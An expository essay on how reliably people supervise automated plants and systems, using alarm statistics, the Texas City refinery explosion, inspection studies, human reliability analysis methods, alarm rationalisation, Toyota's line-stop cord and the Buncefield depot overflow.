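People tend to assume that a reliable machine is working properly when it gives no warning, and they learn to ignore alarms that are often false. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call the neglect of useful automation "disuse" and say that false alarms commonly cause it. They attribute many false alarms to designers, who often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is.

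Suppose one event in 1,000 is a real fault, and an alarm detects 90% of real faults but also sounds for 5% of harmless events. In 100,000 events, the alarm catches 90 of the 100 real faults and also sounds for 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless events. Only 90 of the 5,085 warnings, or just under 1.8%, are real.

An operator who dismissed all these warnings unread would be right more than 98% of the time. Experience would rarely correct the habit, since there is about a 40% chance that 50 warnings in a row are all false. If each check takes five minutes, operators spend nearly five hours checking for every real fault they find. The work seems pointless on most days, though it may be well worth the time if the fault could destroy the plant.

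Making the alarm better at detecting faults hardly changes this. The table shows how different adjustments to the alarm affect the results for the same 100,000 events.

| Real faults detected | Harmless events that set it off | Real warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
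| 70% | 0.5% | 70 | about 500 | 12% |

An alarm that misses more faults can make a plant safer if operators check more of its warnings. If operators are so tired of the original alarm that they check only half of its warnings, they will catch about 45 of the 100 faults. If they check every warning from the alarm in the last row, they will catch 70. That result requires them to check every warning even though about seven in eight are still false.

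Some people silence alarms. Strauch cites a 1987 passenger train accident that killed 16 people, which investigators attributed to operators silencing an alert. Repeated false alarms may also explain why a Citigroup trader closed an important warning in 2020.

People may also dismiss a real warning if they know a harmless explanation for it. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. According to Strauch, alarms sounded almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, but the operators thought they were seeing column separation, a break in the flow that can occur where a pipeline rises and falls with the land. The remedy for column separation is to raise the pressure, so they ran the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, and forced more oil out of the burst pipe.

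Operators in the control centre misread the alarms for more than 17 hours, until a company employee at the site told them that the pipeline had burst. More than 800,000 gallons of oil spilled, and the clean-up cost over $1 billion. The operators had asked for help, but the supervisors they called agreed with the wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge had warned that a more senior person is little use in an emergency if they too are out of practice. The operators had trained on simulators, but investigators found that the training had become routine and did not prepare them to recognise this rupture.

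## How much of the failure lies with the organisation rather than the supervisor?

Managers decide which instruments to repair, how many operators to employ and how many days in a row each one works. One explanation of failed supervision is that these decisions matter more than anything the supervisor does on the day. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery is one of the best-documented examples. On 23 March 2005, operators there overfilled a column during a startup, and the explosions and fires that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the main account, draws on 370 interviews and on computer data from five years of earlier startups.

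### Three hours of filling

The column was 170 feet tall and separated lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. The night shift partly filled it and stopped. The day shift resumed at 9:51 am and pumped in liquid at about 20,000 barrels a day, but for three hours almost none flowed out through the valve at the bottom. The board operator had closed that valve because he believed he had been told not to send the heavier product to storage. The colleague who gave him the instructions by phone and radio thought he had said something different, and nobody had written the instructions down.

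The board operator therefore knew that the valve was shut, but not that the column was overfilling. The column's level instrument covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. It measured buoyancy, so once liquid covered it, its reading followed the liquid's density, which fell as a furnace heated the column. At 1:04 pm the screen showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the real level was 158 feet. The reading had been falling all morning, as the operator expected in a warming column. A second high-level alarm failed to sound, and the sight glass for checking the level by eye had been unusable for years.

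Comparing the flows into and out of the column would have revealed the problem, but they appeared on separate screens. The outflow reading was also wrong, at about 4,100 barrels a day, but the two figures side by side would still have shown the column gaining nearly 16,000 barrels a day. After operators at Milford Haven missed the same kind of imbalance, HSE recommended displays that summarise such flows and an automatic device, such as a feed shutdown, to prevent overfilling, but the Texas City column had neither.

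At about 1:14 pm the relief valves opened and sent liquid into a drum with an open stack instead of a flare. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at 1:20. All the dead were contractors who were not needed for the startup. They were in or near office trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

### Decisions made before the startup

BP had assessed the board operator's workload and found that running three units in a steady state took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. On 23 March one person did this and managed the startup as well. The refinery had combined two operators' jobs into one in 1999, when BP cut its fixed costs by nearly 25%. An internal review in 2001 called for two board operators at every planned startup, but managers did not apply this to the section that exploded. The only supervisor on shift who knew the unit left at 10:47 am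 for a family emergency, and nobody with similar experience replaced him.

The board operator had also worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five to six hours a night. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board estimates that he had lost 43.5 hours of sleep over that period and concludes that fatigue probably contributed. It notes that the crew kept relieving the column's pressure without working out why it was rising. Rested people also fixate on symptoms, so this is weak evidence of fatigue, but the schedule probably impaired his work.

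Operators had reported the faulty level instrument before the startup, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair it and planned to do so afterwards. When technicians began checking the critical alarms, a supervisor told them there was no time for more checks, then initialled the form to record the checks as complete.

Managers knew they were relying more on people. In a 2004 strategy document, they chose to depend on staff and operating controls where possible instead of buying new hardware, and acknowledged that staff would have to "operate within the shrinking margin for error". Between 1998 and 2004, the company cut the training department's staff from 28 to eight and halved its budget. The operators had no simulator to practise on.

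There had been plenty of warning in previous startups. In 15 of the 19 startups since April 2000, including the last one, operators filled the column beyond the range of the level instrument. Under the written procedure, they should have filled it to 50% of that range. But the level often swung sharply during startup, and losing the liquid at the bottom could damage the furnace, so operators kept the level high. Hollnagel and Dekker call this a difference between work as imagined, in the procedure, and work as done. Keeping the level high reduced a danger the operators knew about but increased another that their training had not covered.

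Managers could have found this pattern in the computer records. They had a program for tracking when units went outside their safe limits, but it had no limit for this column's level, and nobody had activated its reporting feature. They investigated none of the 18 earlier startups.

BP's own investigators put more weight on the crew. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reports their conclusion that staff had failed to follow established procedures and that this "greatly increased" the consequences. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) reports that they also identified system causes, and that their critical factors included the location of the trailers and the design of the stack. The two investigations agree on much of what happened. Following the procedure would probably have prevented the explosion, but managers had tolerated departures from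 it for years.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more pessimistic argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some technologies will eventually produce a major accident even if capable people run them well. These technologies have two properties:

- **Interactive complexity:** parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see.
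- **Tight coupling:** each event quickly causes the next, which leaves little time or slack for anyone to intervene.

Perrow's theory applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. That excludes a row of dominoes, which is tightly coupled but easy to predict, and a university, a complex organisation whose staff usually have weeks to correct a mistake. In a system with both properties, a major accident becomes more probable over time regardless of the steps people take to improve safety, according to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for health care researchers. One of Perrow's main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," he wrote, as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019).

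Part of the Texas City accident fits this theory well. Shortly before 1 pm, the board operator finally got liquid flowing out of the column. This hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the cold liquid coming in. The column's contents heated quickly and expanded, so the level at the top kept rising even though the column was now losing liquid. Starting the outflow was the right action, but it helped push liquid over the top, and the operator had no practical way of foreseeing this.

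That explanation doesn't fit the previous three hours well. Liquid was going in and not coming out, which is a simple fault, and the crew had time to stop the feed.

Other researchers replied to Perrow by studying organisations that seemed to run dangerous technology with very few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. The usual examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that this work began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Staff at these organisations are preoccupied with failure, pay close attention to daily operations and are reluctant to accept simple explanations. They would have investigated the first startup in which the level went off the scale, even though it ended safely.

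Bourrier (2011) notes that high-reliability researchers decided in advance which organisations counted as highly reliable. They could describe the habits that successful organisations shared, but without a comparison group they could not show that these habits caused the success. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. But Leveson, a safety engineer, is more confident than Perrow that people can make such systems safe.

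A better test would be to rate the practices of many similar plants, then count their subsequent accidents. If the high-reliability researchers are right, the well-run plants should have far fewer. If Perrow is right, major accidents should continue even at the best plants, and should come from interactions nobody foresaw.

Major accidents are so rare that it is difficult to tell whether well-run plants have fewer of them. Suppose a badly run plant has one every 100 years and a well-run plant has one every 200 years. If researchers follow 20 plants of each kind for ten years, they should expect about two accidents at the badly run plants and one at the well-run plants. Chance could easily produce that difference, or hide it.

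Texas City can't settle the dispute, because both sides would expect a badly run plant to have accidents. It does show that a major accident in a complex plant need not be a normal accident in Perrow's sense, since a working level instrument or an automatic feed shutdown would probably have prevented it. This doesn't refute Perrow, because he applied his theory to very few accidents, as Bourrier points out.

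### Who should take the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

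The idea only partly fits the board operator at Texas City. He had real control over the filling, because he could have opened the valve or stopped the feed, but he had no control over the trailers, the open stack or the decision to postpone the repair. Over the previous 15 years, managers had considered several proposals to remove such stacks and carried out none, mainly because of the cost. The operator can arguably be blamed for the overfilling, but blaming him for all 15 deaths would be a clear example of what Elish describes.

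There is still a good case for holding individuals accountable. The supervisor who initialled the alarm checks knew that the technicians had not finished them, and the false record could mislead anyone who relied on it. If nobody answers for false records, a signature on a safety form means very little. Blaming "the organisation" can also protect the managers who cut the budgets and ignored the recommendations, and who could be held accountable too.

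The psychologist James Reason proposed a compromise he called a just culture, which protects people who report errors from punishment unless they were reckless or did something similarly serious. One test is whether other competent people would have done the same. The startup records suggest that they would have filled the column too high. The false signature might also pass this test, because people at the refinery commonly ticked off steps that nobody had completed, but a common practice can still be reckless.

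Blame can also make supervision worse. In their 2005 safety plan, issued before the explosion, Texas City managers listed as a key risk that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". Without those reports, managers were less likely to learn which instruments were failing.

### What looked obvious afterwards

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. At Texas City, one high-level alarm did work, and it was active throughout the startup. Knowing about the explosion makes the crew's failure to heed it look inexcusable. But over the 19 startups, operators had exceeded that alarm's threshold 65 times and run the column for more than 50 hours with it active, and none of the earlier startups had ended in an explosion. The alarm therefore did little to distinguish this startup from an ordinary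 one, and the crew had learned from experience to discount it, much as the research on complacency would suggest.

The same bias can distort judgements of managers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found significant process safety problems at all five of BP's American refineries, but only Texas City had an explosion on this scale that year. Poor management makes an accident more likely but not certain. Investigators who look for a poor safety culture after a disaster will usually find some evidence of one.

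Warnings written beforehand are the best protection against this bias. The operators had reported problems with the level instrument, the 2001 review had asked for a second board operator, and a list of key risks for 2005 included "Texas City kills someone". The trading firms had notice too. Knight had fixed only the system at fault after its 2011 loss, and Citigroup's regulator had repeatedly warned it about its controls. These warnings show that managers knew about important weaknesses, although they could not have known which one would cause a disaster first.

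### Would a different supervisor have done better?

Replacing or retraining the board operator would probably not have been enough for BP to make another accident much less likely. Only one of the 19 startups in the records kept both the level within the instrument's range and the pressure within its alarm limit, which suggests that the operator's own carelessness or lack of skill was not the main cause.

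If Perrow is right, replacing or retraining the operator might prevent a repeat of this accident, but it would not make anyone better at foreseeing the next unexpected interaction, and a major accident would still happen eventually. Elish's argument, which is more about blame than accident rates, implies that a new operator would have the same limited control and be blamed for the next accident.

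If the organisation was the main cause, a replacement operator would face the same faulty instrument, divided display and long hours, and would soon learn the same shortcuts. Retraining might help if operators lacked knowledge, such as how to compare the flows, but it would help less if they were too busy or tired to use it. High-reliability researchers would add that dismissing the operator could discourage his colleagues from reporting their own mistakes.

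In December 2005, nine months after the explosion, a column overfilled during a startup at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana. The outlet valve was closed, a newly installed level instrument had failed, and the pressure gauges that might have revealed the problem were not working. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that flames shot out of two furnaces. A second overfill at a different refinery is what we would expect if the organisation was at fault, although one more case can't rule out individual mistakes at both refineries.

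## How often does human supervision succeed?

Accident reports can't be used to calculate how often supervision succeeds, because investigators mostly study cases where it failed. If a plant operator notices a stuck valve and closes another one in time, production continues and the company has little reason to publish anything. A trading firm that cancels a mistaken order has even less reason, since the news would be embarrassing. A Citigroup trader's discovery of the $444 billion error became public only because the basket had already lost the firm $48 million. If ten dangerous faults led to accidents, supervisors could have caught 10 of 20 faults or 990 of 1,000, and the ten inquiry reports might look much the same.

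One of the few published rescues comes from a hospital. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Kelly and Boring, 2009), describes a physicist who picked up the wrong patient's chart and programmed a radiation machine from it. He and a doctor checked the machine's printout against the chart, and the two matched because both were wrong. As the treatment began, an observer asked how long it would last. The doctor said about 90 seconds and the physicist said more than 400, so the doctor looked at the chart again and found the mistake. The case was recorded because the patient's lips had by then received an unintended dose, and it would probably have gone unreported if the observer had asked a minute earlier.

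The same problem affects some widely quoted statistics. Kelly and Boring reproduce figures from a 1994 handbook that link human error to 80–90% of accidents in the chemical industry, 60–87% in the airline industry and 65% in commercial nuclear power. These are shares of accidents, so they don't measure how often people fail. If operators catch 999 of every 1,000 faults and the one they miss causes an accident, human error contributes to every accident even though the operators are 99.9% reliable. People other than the supervisor may also make many of the errors. Kelly and Boring conclude that mistakes that go unnoticed before an accident, such as poor design or maintenance, contribute at least as much as the ones that trigger it.

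Texas City is a partial exception, because the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had computer data on the uneventful startups as well as the fatal one. Judged by outcome, supervision succeeded in 18 of 19 startups, or 95%. But the level and the pressure both stayed within their limits in only one startup, so by that stricter standard supervision succeeded about 5% of the time. Neither figure is a fair estimate for refineries in general, because investigators examined these records only because the last startup ended in an explosion.

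### The case that people keep automated systems working

Hollnagel and Dekker credit improvisation with keeping imperfect designs running. They also argue that engineers have a distorted view of people because they have traditionally learned from what went wrong. Better planning never completely closes the gaps in a design, because demands and resources keep changing. On this view, forcing people to behave more uniformly would make systems less reliable. Hollnagel has called the study of how ordinary work succeeds Safety-II, to distinguish it from the study of failures.

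They apply the same reasoning to written procedures, citing evidence that departing from a procedure can be safer than following it in unusual situations. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software pushed the nose down in two fatal crashes. Pilots did not know the software existed before the first crash, so that crew had to improvise. However, neither crew saved the aircraft, so the example also counts against relying on people.

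The argument is convincing evidence that many systems would soon stop without people, but much weaker evidence that people supervise them reliably. Operators may make dozens of small adjustments in a shift and see the result of each within minutes, which helps them become skilled. A dangerous fault, however, might occur only once in several years. A plant could therefore depend on its operators every day even if they missed one dangerous fault in three. The adjustments can also cause harm, as they did at Texas City, where operators overfilled the column to protect the furnace.

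To calculate a success rate, researchers would need to know how many dangerous faults occurred, how many of them people caught, and what would have happened if nobody had intervened. The last is the hardest to establish. When an operator closes a valve because the liquid level is high, an automatic trip might have closed it a minute later anyway, so counting every intervention as a success would exaggerate what people contribute.

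### Factory inspectors

Inspection is easier to measure because researchers can give inspectors parts with known defects and count how many they find. In 2012, Judi See reviewed research since the 1950s for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Her *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014) summarises that review. Error rates of 20–30% were common, and inspectors missed defects more often than they rejected good parts. Performance varied widely between inspectors, each inspector's performance varied over time, and no defect was caught by every inspector.

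See then tested professional inspectors, who checked foil tabs from nuclear weapon components for creases, tears and other flaws. Participants needed at least a year's experience and trained on the task until they reached 90% accuracy. They spent about a minute on each tab, decided whether to reject it, and rated their confidence.

*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) reports that 82 inspectors examined 140 parts and correctly rejected 85% of the defective ones, compared with an industry average of 80%. But they also rejected 35% of the good parts, which is unusually high. In a batch of 10,000 parts with 100 defective ones, inspectors performing at these rates would catch 85 defective parts, miss 15, and reject 3,465 good ones. About 0.23% of the parts they accepted would be defective, compared with 1% of the original batch.

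Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a single measure of sensitivity:

*d′ = z(share of defective parts rejected) − z(share of good parts rejected)*

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For these inspectors, d′ is 1.04 − (−0.39), or about 1.4. An inspector with the same sensitivity who rejected only 5% of good parts would catch about 41% of the defects. The calculation is rough because it treats 82 people as a single inspector and assumes that good and bad parts are equally variable, but it shows how much of the 85% came from a willingness to reject parts. An ordinary factory could not afford to scrap a third of its good products, so it would have to accept more misses or make its inspectors more sensitive.

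A second inspection works best when the two inspectors tend to miss different defects. If each missed 15% of defects, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only about 2%. See tested a more limited version, in which a second inspector re-examined only the parts that the first had judged with low or medium confidence. Her early impression was that this might help, but in the final results it was neither effective nor efficient, probably for two reasons. Nobody re-examined the parts that the first inspector had confidently misjudged. Some defects are also hard for everyone to detect, since accuracy in the preliminary data ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect. If one inspector has a 10% chance of seeing a flaw, two have only a 19% chance.

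Rates elsewhere vary with the task. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, gives a minimum error rate of one in 1,000, mainly for very simple accept-or-reject decisions. At the other extreme, it reports detection rates of around 50% for liquid penetrant testing, in which inspectors look for a liquid that reveals surface cracks.

Hiring better inspectors is difficult because their accuracy is hard to predict. In seven studies, more than 1,000 airport security officers differed greatly in how well they spotted threats in X-ray images. Researchers tried to predict who would do best using tests of eyesight, intelligence and visual search, but no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

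An 80% success rate is poor only if an alternative does better. See and colleagues describe a 1983 study in which neither unaided people nor a fully automatic system inspected jet engine bearings effectively. Later studies typically found that people and machines did better together than either did alone.

Someone supervising an automated process might do better or worse than these inspectors. An inspector examines every part, whereas someone watching an inspection machine has little to do until it fails. See and colleagues warn that this may make the vigilance decrement worse. Defects can also become too rare for a person to stay alert. If one part in a million is defective, an inspector who checks one part a minute for 2,000 hours a year will encounter a defect about once every eight years on average. But a fault in a chemical plant may show up on several instruments, and an operator usually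 has colleagues to consult.

### Control-room operators

Serious faults in nuclear plants are so rare that engineers mostly estimate how often operators will fail rather than count actual failures, a practice called human reliability analysis. Its best-known reference work is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (draft 1980, final version 1983). The handbook assigns a probability of error to small steps, such as reading a gauge or choosing the right switch, and analysts combine these to estimate the chance that a whole task will fail. The estimated chance that an operator fails to respond to a particular alarm rises with the number of alarms sounding at the same time.

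Milford Haven makes the direction of that relationship easy to believe, but the exact numbers are less certain. Many of the handbook's figures rest on expert judgement or on extrapolation from other tasks, because real alarm floods are too rare and varied for failure rates to be counted directly. The NRC investigated judgement as a source of such estimates, and in 1983 published procedures for asking experts how likely an error was. Experts can probably rank tasks by difficulty quite well, but it is much harder for them to tell a failure rate of one in 100 from one in 1,000, since few people see 1,000 examples of the same emergency.

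Simulators provide some direct measurements. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had 24 groups of operators from three utilities go through ten exercises in a simulated control room while a computer recorded their response times and errors. But operators in such exercises know that something is about to go wrong, so they probably respond faster than a crew on an ordinary night shift.

Kelly and Boring teach a simpler method called SPAR-H. The analyst starts by assuming that, under ordinary conditions, operators misdiagnose a fault once in 100 times and carry out an action wrongly once in 1,000 times. The analyst then multiplies these rates to reflect the circumstances. Some of the multipliers for diagnosis are as follows.

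| Circumstances | Chance of misdiagnosis multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Over 30 minutes available, and more than twice the time normally needed | 0.01 |
| Good display | 0.5 |
| High stress | 2 |
| Extreme stress | 5 |
| Highly complex fault | 5 |
| Barely enough time | 10 |
| Little training or experience | 10 |
| Missing or misleading display | 50 |
| No procedure | 50 |

Under ordinary conditions, an operator who must diagnose a fault and then act succeeds about 98.9% of the time. With barely enough time, the error rates for diagnosis and action both rise tenfold, and success falls to about 89%. High stress doubles the error rates again and lowers success to about 78%, close to the typical factory inspector's rate. The method therefore supports both sides of the argument about human reliability, since the same operator can be very reliable or quite unreliable depending on the conditions.

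But the multipliers are less precise than they look. For an operator with barely enough time, a misleading display and extreme stress, they give a misdiagnosis probability of 0.01 × 10 × 50 × 5 = 25. No probability can exceed 1, so analysts have to apply a correction when several bad conditions coincide. Nobody has measured each multiplier separately and shown that their effects multiply, so they are best understood as a consistent way of scoring conditions.

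The method would have given the Milford Haven operators only a 1% chance of misdiagnosing the fault. They had a misleading display and were probably under high stress, which together multiply the basic figure by 100, but they also had about five hours, and the multiplier for ample time cancels this out. Their failure doesn't refute the estimate, since at that rate one crew in 100 would still fail, and the public would hear mainly about that crew. However, the hundredfold reduction for time looks too large in this case, because the valve display stayed wrong all morning.

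By 2009 analysts could choose from more than 50 such methods. Kelly and Boring note that the NRC was moving from developing new methods to validating those it had, which suggests that no one had tested them much against real performance.

### A tenfold reduction in risk

Chemical and oil companies use a much simpler rule. When their engineers calculate how well a plant is protected, they normally assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces the risk by no more than a factor of ten. In other words, they assume that the alarm and the operator together have a probability of failure on demand of at least 0.1. The engineers then multiply the frequency of the initial upset by the failure probability of each safeguard:

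*accidents per year = upsets per year × probability that safeguard 1 fails × probability that safeguard 2 fails*

Suppose the solvent tank's inlet valve sticks open once every 10 years, and a trip that fails once in 100 demands can also stop the flow.

| Safeguards | Accidents per year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Alarm and operator | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 100 years |
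| Trip | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Alarm, operator and trip | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 10,000 years |

The operator is valuable here despite failing one time in ten, because upsets are rare and the trip stops most of those the operator misses. Without the trip, a company with 50 such tanks should expect one overflow every two years. An equally reliable operator who faced ten upsets a year without a trip would have an accident every year on average. Whether 90% reliability is good enough therefore depends as much on how often the machine fails and what other safeguards exist as on the operator.

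The limit of ten is a convention that a single plant cannot practically check. If the valve sticks once in 10 years, the plant would need 1,000 years to observe 100 responses. There can be better evidence for the trip's figure of one in 100, because technicians can test a trip every few months by feeding it a false high reading and seeing whether the valve closes. Plants can also run drills for operators, but a drill seldom reproduces the surprise, workload and doubt of a real upset.

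The rule also doesn't establish whether a particular operator deserves the credit. Assuming a 90% success rate would be a mistake for an alarm that leaves the operator two minutes to respond, or one that sounds during a flood of other alarms.

### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers can multiply these probabilities only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the trip use the same level sensor, and every failure of the trip is due to this sensor sticking. Whenever the trip fails, the alarm is silent too, so the operator gets no warning. The tank then overflows once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000, as if there were no alarm or operator. If the sensor causes only half of the trip's failures, the tank overflows about once in 1,800 years, still more than five times as often as it would if the safeguards failed independently.

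Two safeguards can fail together because they share a sensor or power supply, because the same technician calibrated both wrongly, or because the same manager postponed repairs to both. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, for example, a gauge stuck, and the alarms that relied on it did not sound.

Two people can also fail together. Kelly and Boring give rules for a first, deliberately pessimistic estimate of how operators will respond to an emergency at a nuclear plant. Under these rules, analysts should assume at least a 10% chance that a single response fails, and at least a 5% chance that several responses in the same accident all fail. If two responses each failed 10% of the time independently, both would fail only 1% of the time. The 5% minimum is higher because whatever confused the operators the first time is likely to confuse them again. Analysts can use lower figures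 after a more detailed study, so these rules differ from the process industry's limit, although both start from one failure in ten.

Another hospital case in the course shows that several people can fail together for the same reason. In November 1992 a doctor was treating an 82-year-old woman with a machine that moved a small radioactive source through tubes in her body. The source would not go into the fifth tube, so the doctor stopped the treatment. A radiation monitor in the room was flashing red, and the doctor and three technologists all knew about it. If each had independently had a 10% chance of dismissing the alarm, all four would have dismissed it once in 10,000 times. But they all believed the monitor was faulty, so they reset it and sent the patient back to her nursing home without using the portable meter, which could have shown whether the alarm was real. The source was still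 inside her and stayed there for almost four days. She died the day after it came out, and the NRC's medical consultant judged the radiation a probable contributing cause.

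## What did factories and trading firms add to human attention, and did it help?

After the Milford Haven explosion, British industry tried to give operators fewer alarms, so that they would have time to read each one and more reason to believe it. The guide most companies use is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), which first appeared in 1999 and is now in its fourth edition. An American standard, ISA-18.2, has similar aims. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), by the IChemE Safety Centre, a British industry body, draws these targets from the two:

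- about one alarm every 10 minutes for each operator's console in steady running
- no more than 10 alarms in any 10 minutes during an upset
- an alarm flood less than 1% of the time
- about 80% of alarms at low priority, 15% at medium and 5% at high.

The upset target has some basis in how fast people work. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an earlier analysis of videos of operators in a realistic simulator, who needed about 49 seconds to deal with each alarm. Other research suggests people should be busy for no more than 80% of the time available. That allows one alarm about every 61 seconds (49 / 0.8), or roughly ten in ten minutes, whereas at Milford Haven an alarm came every 2.3 seconds.

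### Fewer alarms

Companies mainly use two methods to reduce alarms. In rationalisation, a team reviews each alarm, records the reason for it, and removes or changes it if it calls for no action. In the other method, engineers find the few alarms that most often go off needlessly, which they call bad actors, and repair or remove them. For example, a level alarm might sound 200 times a day because someone set it too close to the normal level.

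Reising and Montgomery compared 37 consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants, with EEMUA's targets. About a third met the target for normal running, but none met the target for upsets. Two came close, possibly because they had no serious upset during data collection. Twenty-four consoles received more than 100 alarms in ten minutes at least once. The industry as a whole probably did worse, since companies had more data from their better consoles.

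Four sites also reported what happened when they worked on their alarms.

| Site | What the site did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rationalised alarms on two new units but not on two similar old ones | Old units had up to 7 times the average alarm rate, although the new ones had a complete trip |
| B | Fixed its bad actors once | Nearly 40% fewer alarms |
| C | Began tracking and fixing bad actors routinely, after ten years of rationalisation | About 75% fewer alarms in six months |
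| D | Rationalised, then fixed bad actors every month | About 94% fewer alarms by the third year |

These are large improvements, and Site D achieved its reduction while adding alarms for new equipment. But the sites reported their own successes, and the lead author worked for Honeywell, which sells control systems. Site C still had high alarm rates after major upsets, when operators most need a usable alarm system.

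The usual remedy for upsets is software that changes the alarms to suit the state of the plant. When a compressor trips, for instance, the low-flow alarms downstream are redundant, so the software can hide them. This may be the only practical way to get down to ten alarms in ten minutes, but engineers have to predict which alarms will be redundant. Citigroup's software similarly hid all but eight of the 234 alerts about suspended orders.

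The results also count alarms, not missed faults, so a site could meet every target by deleting useful warnings. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* warns that judging alarm systems mostly by counts could lead companies to cut too many alarms. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean cutting alarms tenfold, and that companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of what the plant is doing. Fewer alarms very probably help an operator who would otherwise ignore most of them, but the published results don't show how many more faults operators catch.

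### Lines that stop themselves

Toyota's approach to supervision began with looms that stopped when a thread broke, built by Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded the car company. An ordinary loom kept weaving flawed cloth until somebody noticed, so it needed close watching, but one worker could look after many of Toyoda's looms. Toyota applied the same principle, which it calls *jidoka*, to the machines in its car plants.

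Workers on the assembly line can pull a cord or press a button when they notice a fault that machines cannot detect. This calls a team leader, who has until the car reaches the end of that workstation to solve the problem. If the team leader needs longer, the line stops. The worker doesn't have to diagnose the fault first or ask a manager's permission.

This system works because a false alarm is cheap. Suppose a worker suspects that a tool is leaving bolts loose on a line that builds one car a minute. Stopping the line for five minutes to check costs $10,000. If the worker is right but says nothing for an hour, the company must repair 60 cars at $500 each, which costs $30,000. Stopping is therefore worthwhile if the worker is right more than one time in three. If the team leader settles nine out of ten calls without stopping the line, the average cost of a call falls to $1,000, and calling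 is worthwhile if the worker is right more than one time in 30.

The best-known evidence comes from NUMMI, a plant in California that Toyota and General Motors opened together in 1984. NUMMI hired most of its first workers from a GM plant that had built poor cars on the same site, and the quality of its cars soon approached that of Toyota's plants in Japan. But Toyota changed the training, the teamwork and the relationship with the union at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much the cord that let workers stop the line contributed. The cord would also have contributed little if managers had punished people for pulling it.

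Refineries can't simply copy the assembly line's stop cord. A stopped assembly line is safe and can restart in seconds, but every unnecessary shutdown of a chemical unit adds a dangerous restart. The accidents at Bayer and Texas City both happened during startups. Process plants therefore reserve automatic stops for conditions that are clearly more dangerous than a restart.

### Two safeguards at Buncefield

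The petrol tank that overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire on 11 December 2005 had an independent automatic shutoff. The main account is *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the Competent Authority, the British regulators responsible for major accident hazards.

The tank held 6 million litres and had two devices to prevent overfilling. A gauge sent the level to a screen in the control room and set off three alarms as the tank filled. If the level rose above those alarm points, a separate switch was supposed to sound another alarm and automatically close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

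| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:50 pm, 10 December | Petrol starts flowing into the tank |
| 3:05 am, 11 December | The gauge sticks, and the level on the screen stops rising |
| 5:37 am | Petrol starts to spill from vents in the roof |
| 6:01 am | Someone presses the fire alarm, and the vapour explodes almost immediately |

Because all three alarms depended on the gauge, none of them sounded. The control room staff had two and a half hours to notice the frozen reading. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the lower of two flow rates reported by the Competent Authority, the tank took in nearly a quarter of its capacity in that time. But staff usually relied on an alarm to know when a tank was nearly full, so they took the silence to mean there was still room. The screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and this tank's window was at or near the back of a stack of others. People elsewhere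 controlled the flow in that pipeline, and the control room staff had no independent reading of it.

The Joint Research Centre adds that a function of the gauging system could have helped. Operators could enter how a tank's level was meant to move, and the system would raise an alarm if it moved differently. Staff had not been using this function as intended, and it appears nobody had set it up correctly for this tank.

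The switch failed for a different reason. It had a test lever, which a padlock was supposed to hold in the working position. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, but lowering it disabled the switch. The manufacturer had not explained this to the contractor that installed the switch, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering. They left the padlock off, so after a test the lever could stay in the lower position or fall into it.

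The main reason to trust an automatic trip more than an operator is that the trip is tested regularly. At Buncefield, however, a test could show that the switch worked and then leave it inoperable, and the tester would have had good reason to record a success.

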